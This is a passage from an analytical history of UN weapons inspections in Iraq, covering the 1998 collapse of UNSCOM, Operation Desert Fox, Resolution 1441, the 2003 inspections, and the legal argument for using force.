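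It also assumes that everyone can see whether the state has complied. Iraq had destroyed weapons without witnesses and could not prove it, so even an American government that wanted to reward disarmament would have had trouble knowing when Iraq had earned the reward.

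## Why did the inspections collapse in 1998?

By 1997 Iraq's leaders doubted that anything they did would end the sanctions, and UNSCOM could not confirm that Iraq had disarmed. Over the next fourteen months Iraq repeatedly stopped cooperating. It backed down in November 1997, February 1998 and November 1998, each time as American forces gathered in the Gulf. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and the inspections ended.

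### American inspectors and presidential sites

Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, took over UNSCOM from Ekéus in 1997. On 29 October that year, Tariq Aziz wrote to the Security Council that Iraq would no longer deal with UNSCOM's American staff. He gave them a deadline to leave and asked UNSCOM to withdraw its "cover" from the American U-2 spy plane, according to UNSCOM's chronology. The Council responded on 12 November by banning travel by the Iraqi officials responsible for obstruction. The next day Iraq ordered the Americans out at once, and Butler withdrew most of the other inspectors too.

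President Clinton sent an aircraft carrier to the Gulf on 14 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An Escalation of Tensions*. Russia then persuaded Iraq to take back the full staff, and inspections resumed on 22 November. At an emergency meeting of UNSCOM's commissioners, the Russian commissioner proposed giving each permanent member of the Security Council its own deputy chairman. The only deputy at the time was Duelfer, an American, who recalls that the Russian presented this "with a straight face" as a way to make UNSCOM more efficient. The other commissioners did not agree.

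In December Iraq told Butler that it would close a new category of "Presidential and Sovereign" sites to inspectors. On 13 January it stopped a team led by Scott Ritter, an American it accused of spying, because it said the team had too many Americans and Britons. By late January the argument was about eight presidential sites. These were compounds of up to ten square miles with as many as 700 buildings, according to James Phillips, writing in 2002 for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank.

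Duelfer says UNSCOM objected to Iraq's claim that it had a right to put places such as the palaces off limits, because inspectors who accepted one such category could not vouch for the rest of the country. He says UNSCOM did not expect to find weapons in the palaces, but American officials trying to build public support for an attack talked about anthrax hidden there. Duelfer thought these presentations were absurd, and they gave Iraq an opening to joke about chemical weapons under Saddam's bed.

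In early February the United States added 42 aircraft and 2,200 marines to its forces in the Gulf. On 11 February the American commander said he could strike within a week. The same day, Iraq offered to open the eight sites to inspectors chosen by the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, but the United States and Britain dismissed the offer.

### Annan's agreement of February 1998

Annan flew to Baghdad on 20 February and met Saddam for three hours on 22 February, according to Reuters' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998). In the memorandum signed on 23 February, Iraq repeated its promise of immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access, and the United Nations promised to respect Iraq's concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity. Diplomats accompanied the inspectors at the eight sites under special procedures.

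The inspectors finished their first visits to the sites on 4 April. Duelfer, who led the technical team, says Iraq had had weeks to prepare. He regarded the visits as a survey to help plan real inspections later. To test whether Iraq agreed, he added a reference to "subsequent" inspections to a joint statement. The Iraqi official Amer Rasheed refused to sign anything that said the inspectors were coming back, although the memorandum provided for "initial and subsequent entries", according to UNSCOM's chronology.

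Duelfer was so dismayed by the agreement that he wrote a letter of resignation but never submitted it. He thought Annan had let Iraq go over UNSCOM's head and present itself as the inspectors' equal. Annan had also used the word "cowboys" when he briefed the Council about them.

Access did improve for a time. On 6 May Butler told the Council that access was good enough to end the travel ban, and the Council welcomed the improvement, according to the United Nations. A military threat combined with a negotiated way out had produced better access, even if the special procedures were a poor way to inspect a palace.

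But better access did not settle the old questions about Iraq's weapons. Between February and July, panels of international experts reviewed Iraq's accounts of the nerve agent VX, its missile warheads and its germ weapons, and found all three accounts inadequate. Iraq was still no nearer to getting the report it needed to end the oil embargo.

### Iraq ends cooperation

On 3 August Aziz demanded that Butler certify to the Council that Iraq had disarmed. Butler said he could not, and Aziz suspended the talks. Two days later Iraq halted cooperation until the Council agreed to lift the embargo, reorganise UNSCOM and move it from New York to Geneva or Vienna. In the meantime Iraq would let inspectors visit sites they already monitored but no new ones, an arrangement Duelfer considered virtually useless for detecting a revived programme.

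The Council suspended its regular reviews of the sanctions until Iraq relented, but offered a comprehensive review of Iraq's record if Iraq resumed full cooperation. On 31 October Iraq stopped the monitoring as well. The Council unanimously condemned this as a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687 (United Nations, 1998).

The United States and Britain again built up forces in the Gulf, and on 11 November Butler withdrew his inspectors, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. On 14 November Iraq promised full cooperation. Clinton had already ordered missile strikes by then, but he called them off, according to Inter Press Service (1998). The inspectors returned three days later.

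### Butler's report of 15 December

UNSCOM now had about four weeks to find out whether Iraq meant what it had said. *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998) conveyed Butler's findings to the Council, along with a report from the IAEA. Butler wrote that Iraq had cooperated with most inspections of monitored sites. It had also admitted teams to undeclared sites, except one that was occupied by an Iranian opposition group and that Iraq said was outside its authority.

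His complaints were about documents and about the inspections most likely to turn up something hidden:

- UNSCOM asked for 12 sets of documents and received 64 pages, which did not seem to contain what it wanted.
- Iraq refused to return an air force record of chemical munitions used in the 1980s, which inspectors had found in July.
- Iraqi officials interrupted interviews and prompted the people answering.
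- They placed conditions on photographing bombs, and kept a team out of a building because it was a Friday.
- At a Ba'ath Party headquarters where UNSCOM expected to find banned material, long talks failed to produce satisfactory access.
- At least two other buildings had been cleared or prepared before the inspectors came.

Butler cancelled the remaining searches and concluded that Iraq had not cooperated fully. He insisted that the missing documents existed, though some probably did not, since Iraq had kept poor records of its chemical munitions in wartime. But inspectors had held the air force record in their hands, so Iraq could not claim it was missing.

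The IAEA had made 28 inspections at known sites and 11 at new ones in the same period, and reported that Iraq had given it the cooperation it needed. Few questions remained about Iraq's nuclear programme, while UNSCOM was still searching security buildings for documents and concealed material. Annan called UNSCOM's picture "mixed" and gave the Council three options: decide there was no basis yet for a comprehensive review, allow Iraq more time, or hold the review anyway.

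The bombing began the next day, before the Council had made a decision. Critics suspected that Washington had wanted a report that would justify the attack. Dixon, in the left-wing Australian paper Green Left, quotes a Washington Post story in which unnamed sources said US officials had helped shape Butler's text. This allegation concerns the drafting, and most of the incidents Butler listed were specific enough for Iraq to contest. The United States and Britain decided to treat those incidents as grounds for an attack.

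Butler had pulled his staff out for their safety before the attack. Newspapers later wrote repeatedly that Iraq had expelled them, a mistake that the US media watchdog FAIR catalogued.

### Division in the Security Council

Council members agreed that Iraq was breaking the rules, and even the resolutions of September and November 1998 passed unanimously. But they disagreed about how to respond. Duelfer says that by then Iraq treated such resolutions like parking tickets, because it saw little chance that the Council would authorise force.

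Some of the disagreement was about money. Phillips reports that Iraq owed Russia about $8 billion from Soviet times and had signed more than $4 billion of contracts with it since 1996. Duelfer recalls French officials telling Ekéus that contracts were slipping away. Duelfer also thinks France, Russia and China worried about what inspectors might discover about their past dealings with Iraq. Phillips was arguing for a tougher policy and Duelfer had worked for the US government, so neither was a neutral judge of French and Russian motives. Governments could also oppose an attack because they thought it would fail or kill civilians.

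France and Russia also had a reason to stay on good terms with the United States. Duelfer points out that their vetoes on the Security Council were one of their few means of restraining American power, and the vetoes would lose that value if the United States stopped bringing the issue of Iraq to the Council.

The change of leadership at UNSCOM from Ekéus to Butler may have made matters worse. Duelfer thought Ekéus took more care to keep other governments' support. Hatt, a former British commissioner of UNSCOM, argues in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (2001) that the inspectors could not work coherently once the Council was openly divided, but allows that different leaders might have coped better at the end.

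### The cost of sanctions

The embargo impoverished ordinary Iraqis, who had no say in whether their government disarmed. Hatt writes that Western concern about their suffering was sporadic at first but later became common, and that Iraq exploited it. The conflict between pressing Iraq to disarm and relieving Iraqis' suffering also existed inside the United Nations' Baghdad headquarters, a converted hotel that inspectors shared with aid workers. The aid workers were trying to help people who, Duelfer says, were caught between the inspectors and the Iraqi government.

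RFE/RL's *1998 In Review* (1998) describes the dispute as circular. Iraq threatened to stop cooperating unless sanctions ended, and the Council replied that it could not end them until the inspectors had finished.

The Council had partly got around this with the oil-for-food programme, which from 1996 let Iraq sell some oil and spend the proceeds on civilian goods under UN supervision. On the day Annan arrived in Baghdad in February 1998, the Council more than doubled the amount Iraq could sell. Humanitarian need made the increase hard to oppose, but the larger sales left the inspectors with less to offer Iraq in return for cooperating. Duelfer says that by August the oil embargo had become irrelevant to Iraq.

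He also had confidential conversations with Iraqis, and concluded that Iraq gave up on the Council in August. Until then it had tried both to satisfy the Council and to wear down the sanctions. Afterwards it judged each option by whether that option would erode the sanctions further. This is one well-placed American's reading, but it fits what Saddam was telling his advisers, and it explains why Iraq broke off cooperation only three months after the Council had praised its improved access. The loss of any expected reward was probably the most important cause of the collapse, while the Council's division made the consequences of defiance look bearable.

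### The Iraq Liberation Act

On 31 October 1998, the day Iraq stopped the monitoring, Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act. *Operation DESERT FOX* (Conversino, 2005) reports that many people took the law as a sign that Congress wanted to back an Iraqi insurgency with American air cover. In November, Clinton said publicly that changing Iraq's government was part of US policy.

The Iraq Liberation Act, signed in October 1998, cannot have caused Iraq's break with the inspectors that August. Albright's speech of March 1997 had also already made it fairly clear that Washington wanted Saddam gone. But a law is harder to take back than a speech, and this one made it harder for American diplomats to promise Iraq sanctions relief in return for disarmament. In mid-November the United States was demanding that Saddam readmit inspectors while declaring that it wanted him out of power. He readmitted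 them, so threats could still work, but the new policy gave him less reason to keep cooperating once the immediate danger had passed.

### Intelligence collected through UNSCOM

Iraq had accused inspectors of spying since 1991. In early 1999, after the bombing, American newspapers published evidence that it had been partly right.

UNSCOM knew about the best-documented operation and took part in it. In 1996 and 1997, as part of UNSCOM's search for the concealment mechanism, inspectors carried commercial receivers that picked up coded radio traffic among Saddam's security forces. They passed the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis, according to US and UN officials cited in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999).

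Two unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*, said that an American device took over the interception work in 1998. They said it sent its intercepts by satellite to the National Security Agency, the US eavesdropping service, which relayed only some of them to UNSCOM. If they were right, UNSCOM had lost control of information gathered in its name.

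In a March story in The Washington Post, Gellman (1999) reported that the United States had also run a separate eavesdropping operation for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that US technicians who installed equipment for the inspectors had hidden antennas in it to intercept microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their units. The operation's purpose was unrelated to banned weapons. Mother Jones' *Clinton's Other War* (1999) quotes a passage of the Post's story in which Gellman wrote that American officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and decided to take it.

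That account relied on unnamed government employees and on documents describing the classified operation. A White House spokesman told CBS News that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but he would not say whether the United States had kept information from UNSCOM. So the government admitted the joint interception but neither confirmed nor directly denied the secret one.

The United States also allegedly used the intercepts to try to bring down Saddam. People close to Annan said he had seen convincing evidence of this, according to an earlier report by Gellman (1999). American officials denied working with UNSCOM to bring him down and described the intelligence they received as a by-product of the inspectors' work (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

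"Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not," Butler told the Boston Globe, as quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. If Gellman's March report is correct, UNSCOM did facilitate spying, but without knowing it.

Duelfer gave a more detailed defence, saying he saw no difference in principle between photographing an Iraqi convoy from a U-2 and listening to its radios. He said UNSCOM asked governments for experts, that governments did not plant them, and that many ballistic missile experts naturally came from defence establishments. "The Red Cross doesn't have these things," he said. Inspectors signed contracts not to pass on information without permission, but he had no doubt many passed it on when they went home. Inspectors could prepare their missions at an office in Bahrain run by the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and he acknowledged that governments learned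 from it.

These disclosures came too late to cause the collapse, but Iraq had long suspected what they revealed. They also made it much harder to argue for UNSCOM's return.

The bombing gave Iraq a stronger complaint than the newspapers had, because the inspectors' work had helped foreign air forces choose what to bomb, whether or not the inspectors intended it. Conversino writes that the planners benefited from years of UNSCOM's information about Iraq's weapons industry and security services. Inspectors had recorded where factories kept the equipment that would be hardest to replace. Arkin (1999) writes in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* that one of the main targets on the first night was Saddam's sleeping quarters outside Baghdad.

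### Operation Desert Fox

The operation lasted 70 hours, over four nights from 16 to 19 December. US and British forces flew more than 600 sorties and fired about 325 Tomahawk missiles from ships and submarines, along with 90 cruise missiles from bombers. Conversino breaks down the 97 sites they struck:

| Type of target | Sites struck |
|---|---|
| Air defences | 32 |
| Command and control | 20 |
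| Security forces, including the Special Republican Guard | 18 |
| Weapons industry and production | 11 |
| Republican Guard headquarters and barracks | 9 |
| Airfields | 6 |
| Oil refinery at Basra | 1 |

Clinton said the mission was to attack Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological programmes and its ability to threaten its neighbours. Yet only 11 of the 97 sites made the kind of weapons inspectors were looking for, and nearly all of those were missile sites. Planners avoided chemical and germ stores, where a bomb might release the contents, and factories that also had civilian uses. William Cohen, the US defence secretary, conceded that a germ weapons plant could fit in a room the size of the one he was speaking in.

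The emphasis on security forces made many observers suspect another purpose. The Washington Institute's *Air Power Against Iraq* concluded that the unstated aims included shaking Saddam's hold on power and restoring American credibility. Clinton had openly mentioned credibility in his televised address and had also called for a new Iraqi government.

The Pentagon's estimates of the damage rose in the following weeks. General Hugh Shelton told the Senate that the strikes had delayed Iraq's missile programme by one to two years, according to *Strikes Damaged More than Expected, Shelton Says* (Kozaryn, 1999). Shelton estimated about 600 casualties in the Special Republican Guard and up to 800 in the Republican Guard, though the second figure was unconfirmed. Official counts of the targets hit differ. Kozaryn reports 64 of 66, while Conversino reports 85% of about 100.

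Some people doubted that Desert Fox had worked. Cordesman warned early on, in *The Military Effectiveness Of Desert Fox*, that the supposed triumph might prove to be a failure. Duelfer thought Iraq had had weeks of warning to move equipment into the open and cared little about the buildings. He had once seen Iraqi officials offer to move a factory's wall and gate because an UNSCOM camera cable was too short. But General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, said later analysis showed that many of the buildings had not been empty. The Iraq Survey Group confirmed in 2004 that several important missile facilities were badly damaged, so Zinni seems to have been closer to the truth, at least about the missile plants.

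### Did force enforce the inspections or end them?

The argument that force upheld the inspections relies on the threats made before the bombing. Iraq backed down in February and November 1998 when an attack seemed close, and in November the United States had already ordered strikes. Phillips concluded that Saddam would accept meaningful inspections only if he expected a war that would destroy his regime. The 1998 threats got inspectors back in, but the February agreement held for only a little over five months and the November promise for about four weeks.

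The bombing was a different kind of pressure because it came with no demand that Iraq could meet. When a reporter asked Cohen whether Iraq could stop the attacks by complying, he said they would continue until the United States was satisfied with the damage. Article XII of the draft agreement would require an attacker to state its conditions for stopping, and Desert Fox would not have met that requirement.

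Iraq also knew that the bombing would be short. Aziz told reporters that it might last up to four days, and he was right. Ramadan was about to begin, and Zinni saw no military reason to continue. Duelfer thinks Iraq learned that the regime no longer faced a serious threat. In his view, the strikes had the opposite effect on Iraq's behaviour from the one intended.

Russia called the strikes "unprovoked" and recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London, and China demanded that they stop. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM back in. A year later the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, which had less independence, and offered to suspend sanctions after 120 days of good cooperation, according to the Washington Institute. Iraq still kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM had left. Duelfer says Iraq admitted the IAEA in December 1999, but only for ordinary safeguards inspections,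 which had missed Iraq's bomb programme before 1991.

The inspection system was already partly failing before the bombing. UNSCOM's disarmament work had been stopped for most of the time since August, and Butler had just reported that he could not do it. But some of the monitoring was still working, and the IAEA was getting what it asked for. The monitoring and the IAEA's work both ended when the inspectors withdrew. If the Council had given Iraq more time, Iraq would probably have kept obstructing the hardest searches, but inspectors would still have been visiting its factories.

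After 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, quoted by Conversino, found that missile work had accelerated once the inspectors left. Iraq spent heavily on it, hired foreign experts, began work on longer-range missiles and negotiated with suppliers in North Korea and Russia. Sanctions were also weakening, so the bombing does not fully explain the acceleration. The Survey Group did not estimate how long the strikes had delayed the missiles. The delay may have been a year or two, but Iraq then used the absence of inspectors to make up the time.

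Little evidence suggests that the strikes ended any chemical, biological or nuclear programme. Conversino writes that Iraq had apparently mothballed these programmes in the mid- to late 1990s. The Air Force Historical Support Division's *1998* calls the effect on them "not clear". The United States could not check the damage because the inspectors had left. UNSCOM's last accounts left nearly 32,000 chemical munitions and 4,000 tons of ingredients unaccounted for, and no inspector could narrow those gaps for the next four years.

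## Why did war come in 2003 with inspectors back in Iraq?

Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 because the United States was threatening to invade. They had better access than UNSCOM had in 1998 and found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The invasion began in March 2003 anyway. Before the inspections started, Washington had already adopted a policy of removing Saddam Hussein, and four months of searching could not change the minds of governments that were sure he had weapons.

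### The Carnegie proposal

In the summer of 2002, most Americans who discussed Iraq saw a choice between leaving its suspected weapons alone and overthrowing its government. Jessica Mathews proposed a third option in the Carnegie Endowment collection, after three months of discussions with former inspectors and military experts. The Security Council would send the inspectors back, backed by a multinational army called the "Inspections Implementation Force". If Iraq obstructed them, the United States would be free to invade.

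Charles Boyd, a retired US air force general, outlined a force with an armoured cavalry regiment on the Jordanian border, one or two air-mobile brigades in eastern Turkey, and at least two more brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The head of the inspectorate would decide, without asking the Security Council, when troops should accompany a team. He could also withdraw his inspectors from a site and have aircraft destroy it.

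Before an escorted inspection, the force's commander would announce a no-fly and no-drive zone over a whole region, so that Iraq could not guess the destination. Boyd wanted enough aircraft to enforce this ban over two-thirds of the country for up to 24 hours. The aircraft would attack any Iraqi forces that moved and the bases they came from. The ban was meant to stop trucks from driving off ahead of inspectors, as they had in the 1990s, but it did not address the burning of papers indoors.

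Robert Gallucci explained the case for armed escorts at an Arms Control Association event that October. He recalled that his team had only video cameras when Iraqis took documents back by force the day before the car park siege of 1991. With an armed escort there, Iraq would have had to start a battle to do that. Jonathan Tucker disagreed, because he thought soldiers could endanger the inspectors and scientists would not talk freely with a gun pointed at them. He wanted the troops in the region but away from the sites. Boyd's plan partly met this objection, since he expected that perhaps most inspections would not need a large escort.

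The plan also required Washington to promise not to invade on its own for as long as the inspections were working. Mathews argued that Washington could still say it wanted Saddam gone, as it had said about Cuba's government for more than forty years.

The force would have run into the assurance dilemma. Boyd wanted it to be small and multinational enough not to look like an invasion force, but to have enough stored equipment to become one quickly when more troops arrived.

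Another weakness of the proposal, which few people could see at the time, was that Boyd and Mathews assumed Iraq had weapons to give up. Boyd expected the disarmament phase to take less than two years and to end when the head of the inspectorate certified that Iraq had complied. If Iraq had no weapons and could not account for the old ones, the inspectors might have searched for two years without being able to certify compliance. Gallucci and Tucker had the more modest aim of denying Iraq any capability large enough to matter militarily.

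Other Americans thought no such scheme could work. Phillips argued that inspections succeed only when the inspected state cooperates, and that the root problem was the nature of the regime. He wanted a single resolution with a "hair trigger" for military action.

### What resolution 1441 kept and left out

The Council had already softened its terms in December 1999, when Resolution 1284 created UNMOVIC and lowered the standard for suspending sanctions from complete disarmament to progress on agreed tasks. Iraq rejected the resolution. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation chaired by Sir John Chilcot, British intelligence judged in November 2000 that Saddam felt little pressure to negotiate because oil smuggling and illicit trade were bringing in much more money. The Council had improved its offer just as sanctions were weakening, and Saddam still did not expect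 them to end while he was in power.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed American policy, and at the end of that year President Bush decided to pursue regime change in Iraq. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, persuaded him to go through the United Nations first, with an ultimatum on inspections. On 12 September 2002 Bush challenged the General Assembly to act, and four days later Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors "without conditions". The Security Council then negotiated for eight weeks over a tougher resolution and passed it unanimously on 8 November.

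The full text of Resolution 1441 appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). The resolution gave inspectors much of the access that the Carnegie plan had called for, but it did not provide a military force to back them or include a US promise not to attack while inspections were working.

| | Carnegie plan | Resolution 1441 |
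|---|---|---|
| **Sites** | Any site at any time | Any site, with presidential sites on the same terms as the rest |
| **Stopping movement** | No-fly and no-drive zones, enforced by attack | "Exclusion zones" in which Iraq must suspend movement |
| **Protection** | A multinational army | UN guards at the inspectors' own premises |
| **Interviews** | In private, with secure equipment | In private, inside or outside Iraq, with help for families to travel |
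| **If Iraq obstructed** | The United States is free to invade | The Council meets to consider the matter; a reminder of "serious consequences" |
| **If Iraq complied** | No invasion while inspections work | No promise |
| **Time limit** | None | A full Iraqi declaration within 30 days; none for completing the inspections |

The army backing the inspections belonged to the United States and its allies, and they decided when to use it. After the Security Council voted for Resolution 1441, the American delegate said that nothing in it prevented a state from defending itself against Iraq or enforcing earlier resolutions. The French delegate welcomed the removal of "automaticity", meaning any automatic use of force.

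Both sides could vote for the text because its drafters had left open the main questions of how serious a failure would count as a new breach, who would decide, and whether the Council had to pass a second resolution before anyone attacked. Britain's UN ambassador, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, called the American position and that of France and Russia "irreconcilable". Within two weeks, the Washington Institute's *Toward Renewed Weapons Inspections in Iraq?* (2002) suggested that the resolution was popular because each government understood it differently.

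Iraq had reason to doubt that complying with inspections would prevent an invasion. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, reported in February 2002 that Washington was considering an ultimatum on inspections with terms "so high that Saddam Hussein would be unable to comply". The Iraqis presumably did not see that report, but they could have drawn a similar conclusion from American speeches.

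### Four months of inspections

Iraq delivered its declaration on 7 December and said it had no banned weapons. British intelligence found "no serious attempt" to answer the questions UNSCOM had left open. The inspectors had barely started work when, according to a memoir cited by the Iraq Inquiry, Bush told his National Security Council on 18 December, "We've got what we need now, to show America that Saddam won't disarm himself."

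The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* reports that by mid-March UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before, and the IAEA had carried out 237 at 148 sites, 27 of them new. It also lists 16 flights by U-2 and French-built Mirage reconnaissance aircraft, all in the last month. Inspectors got only 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested with Iraqi scientists, even though the resolution let them choose how and where to hold them.

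The one clear violation was the Al Samoud 2, a missile that Iraq had declared but that UNMOVIC concluded exceeded the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq began destroying the missiles under supervision on 1 March. It had destroyed 40 by 8 March, according to a joint statement by UNMOVIC and the IAEA (2003), and 72 missiles and 47 warheads according to another on 17 March, also published by the IAEA (2003). A later United Nations summary gives only 50 missiles, but the running tally is more detailed. Robin Cook, who resigned from Blair's cabinet over the war, asked why it was necessary to attack that week, while inspectors were blocking Iraq's weapons programme.

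The nuclear questions were almost settled. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, told the Council on 7 March that he saw no sign that Iraq had resumed nuclear work since 1998, and that he expected to give a fuller assessment soon. Blix, who now ran UNMOVIC, had more left to resolve. He reported that Iraq had taken more initiatives since the end of January, though these did not amount to immediate cooperation, and that the remaining tasks would take months. An UNMOVIC document dated 7 March listed the open questions, in 29 areas by Blair's count. Jack Straw, Britain's foreign secretary, felt his hair "stand on end" as he read it.

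Inspectors made some progress on old weapons. In 2003 they found anthrax DNA in liquid from two germ bombs dug up at a firing range where Iraq said it had destroyed such bombs in 1991 (UNMOVIC, 2003). This supported Iraq's account of where it had destroyed the bombs, but not of how many.

UNMOVIC worked until 17 March and left the next day. In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) says that Iraq cooperated fully with the withdrawal. Apart from the missiles, UNMOVIC had never found evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned programmes, though Blix added that this did not rule out the existence of banned items. According to the United Nations, he also warned against concluding that something existed "just because it is unaccounted for".

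### Why an empty search proved so little

Finding nothing is evidence that there is nothing to find, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can measure that strength.

Suppose an official is 90% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, and inspectors have a 30% chance of finding them if they exist. In 100 equally likely cases, Iraq would have weapons in 90, and inspectors would find them in 27 of those and miss them in 63. They would also find nothing in the 10 cases without weapons. An empty search therefore leaves 73 cases, 63 of them with weapons, so the official should now be 63/73, or about 86%, sure.

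With a 90% chance of finding the weapons, inspectors would miss them in only 9 cases. The official's belief should then fall to 9/19, or about 47%. In general, if his first belief is P and the chance of detection is d, his belief after an empty search should be

P(1 − d) / [P(1 − d) + (1 − P)]

| Belief before the search | After an empty search, d = 30% | d = 60% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
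| 90% | 86% | 78% | 47% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 91% |

Two officials could therefore read the same inspection reports and reasonably disagree. The British government believed that Saddam had kept weapons, which made P high, and that he was very good at hiding them, which made d low. An official who held both beliefs would learn little from a search that found nothing.

Finding nothing would lower a 90% belief that Iraq had weapons to 10% only if the inspectors had almost a 99% chance of detecting them. Thirteen independent searches, each with a 30% chance of finding the weapons, would be enough. But hundreds of visits to factories are not independent searches if the weapons are in a cellar that nobody has told the inspectors about. Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

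The chance of detection also varied with the weapon. Making material for a nuclear bomb takes large installations, so the IAEA's failure to find any was strong evidence that Iraq was not making such material, but a few drums of anthrax could be hidden almost anywhere. This is one reason ElBaradei could come close to a conclusion while Blix could not.

The calculation leaves out Iraq's behaviour during the search, which mattered more and more to governments. Blair said on 26 January that military action would be justified if Saddam was not cooperating fully, even if inspectors found no weapons. When Blair later proposed a deadline, Blix replied that full cooperation was a nebulous concept. The draft resolution that Britain, the United States and Spain circulated on 7 March required Iraq to be "yielding possession" of all its banned weapons to the inspectors by 17 March. Iraq could hand over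 missiles but had no nerve gas to give up.

### The intelligence failure

Most of the people arguing about Iraq in 2002, including many who opposed an invasion, were wrong about its weapons, as the Iraq Survey Group's searches later showed. Gallucci, for example, wanted inspections instead of war, but said in October 2002 that there was "high confidence" that Iraq had both chemical and biological weapons.

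The Iraq Inquiry found that neither Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee nor its policymakers examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had any weapons or programmes. They had what the Inquiry calls an "ingrained belief" that Iraq had weapons and was concealing them. They kept that belief when the inspectors' searches came up empty, and for a time after the invasion. The suspicion was reasonable, but when nobody checks the opposite explanation, ambiguous evidence seems to confirm the accepted one.

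Ministers then made the intelligence sound firmer than it was. Blair told Parliament in September 2002 that Iraq's weapons programme was "active, detailed and growing", and in March 2003 that it was "palpably absurd" to think Saddam had destroyed his weapons unilaterally. According to the Inquiry, the government's statements sounded certain and did not admit the limits of the intelligence. In 2004 Straw withdrew two lines of reporting, on mobile germ factories and on the regime's intentions, that had supported the pre-war judgements.

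Cook had access to much of the same material and concluded that Iraq probably had no weapons that could reach a city, though it probably kept some battlefield chemical weapons. Blix also had doubts, and in February he told Blair that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" to send 250,000 men into Iraq and find very little. Blair answered that the intelligence was clear.

Fear of terrorism made governments less willing to accept doubt about Iraq's weapons. Several witnesses told the Inquiry that the attacks of September 2001 had changed the "calculus of risk". An official who worried that terrorists might get anthrax could favour war even if the chance that Iraq had any was 47%. But British intelligence judged that Iraq was unlikely to work with al-Qaeda, and that invading would increase the threat from al-Qaeda.

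### An army that would not wait

In July 2002, British officials drafting a paper for ministers recognised that the inspection timetable in resolution 1284 might not fit the American plans for an attack. The Iraq Inquiry found that the final paper did not address this problem.

Once the troops were moving, the military schedule soon ran ahead of the inspection schedule. On 11 December, with inspections just under way, Blair learned that Washington was considering an attack as early as mid-February. He asked Bush in January to let the inspectors work until the end of March or early April. Bush told him on 31 January that the campaign could begin around 10 March. On 20 February Blix said that even a deadline of 15 April would be too early.

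A deployed army made the threat credible, but keeping it there became harder each week. Blair later wrote that American and British commanders feared delay would give Iraq time to prepare and cost lives. Straw told the UN Secretary-General that military considerations could not be allowed to dictate policy, but that the build-up "could not be maintained for ever". An Iraqi official who heard these points might have seen little reason to cooperate, concluding either that the attack would come soon whatever Iraq did or that Iraq only had to hold out until the troops went home.

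In March Blair tried to define "full cooperation" as specific steps that Iraq could take. Britain proposed six tests for Iraq to meet in about ten days, a plan that might have won over undecided Council members such as Chile and Mexico. Washington had little patience for the tests because they might delay the attack. France, Germany and Russia objected that the draft resolution would still authorise force. On 10 March President Chirac said that France would vote no "regardless of the circumstances" because, as of that evening, it saw no grounds for war. He added that war would become inevitable if the inspectors reported that they could not do their job.

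The Inquiry's record makes it hard to accept that France was the main cause of the deadlock, although Blair blamed it. By 11 March the resolution's sponsors could count on only about seven of the nine votes they needed, so they were short even without a veto, and Bush was refusing to postpone the attack. The Inquiry concludes that the US administration alone determined the timing.

The sponsors abandoned their resolution on 17 March, and Bush then gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq. Unlike the demand in resolution 1441, this one could not be satisfied by any concession to the inspectors, and Saddam had already rejected a Russian attempt to persuade him to go. The invasion began on 20 March, Iraqi time.

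### Did the authority to use force revive?

Under the UN Charter, a state may normally use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Britain and the United States relied on resolution 678 of November 1990, which had allowed states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to enforce the demand that Iraq withdraw, enforce later relevant resolutions, and restore peace in the area. Their revival argument was that the 1991 ceasefire had suspended this permission without cancelling it, so a serious Iraqi breach could bring it back.

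The American law professor Ruth Wedgwood had defended a version of this argument in 1998. She reasoned that because national armies under national command had fought the Gulf War, the coalition states could decide for themselves whether the ceasefire should continue. The air raids of January 1993 set a precedent, because the Council had not authorised them in advance.

In *Dealing with the Weapons Inspections Crisis in Iraq*, written after the bombing of December 1998, Zedalis disputed the claim that states already had the authority to attack Iraq. He argued that the coalition states had not behaved as if they could act without the Council. They went to it for the embargo, for permission to enforce the embargo at sea, and for the war, and returned in April 1991 over Iraq's repression of its own people. In March 1998 some members wanted to authorise force if Iraq broke its agreement with Annan,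 but the Council would only threaten the "severest consequences". Zedalis thought this was odd if states could already use force. He also read the "relevant resolutions" in resolution 678 as those about Kuwait, since weapons inspections became an issue only after the war.

His argument from history is stronger than his reading of the text. Resolution 678 also mentions restoring peace and security in the area, which is a wider aim than freeing Kuwait. The preamble to resolution 1441 repeats that aim and describes Iraq's disarmament as a necessary step towards it. The Council decided in 2002 that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach". The revival argument therefore had more support in 2003 than in 1998.

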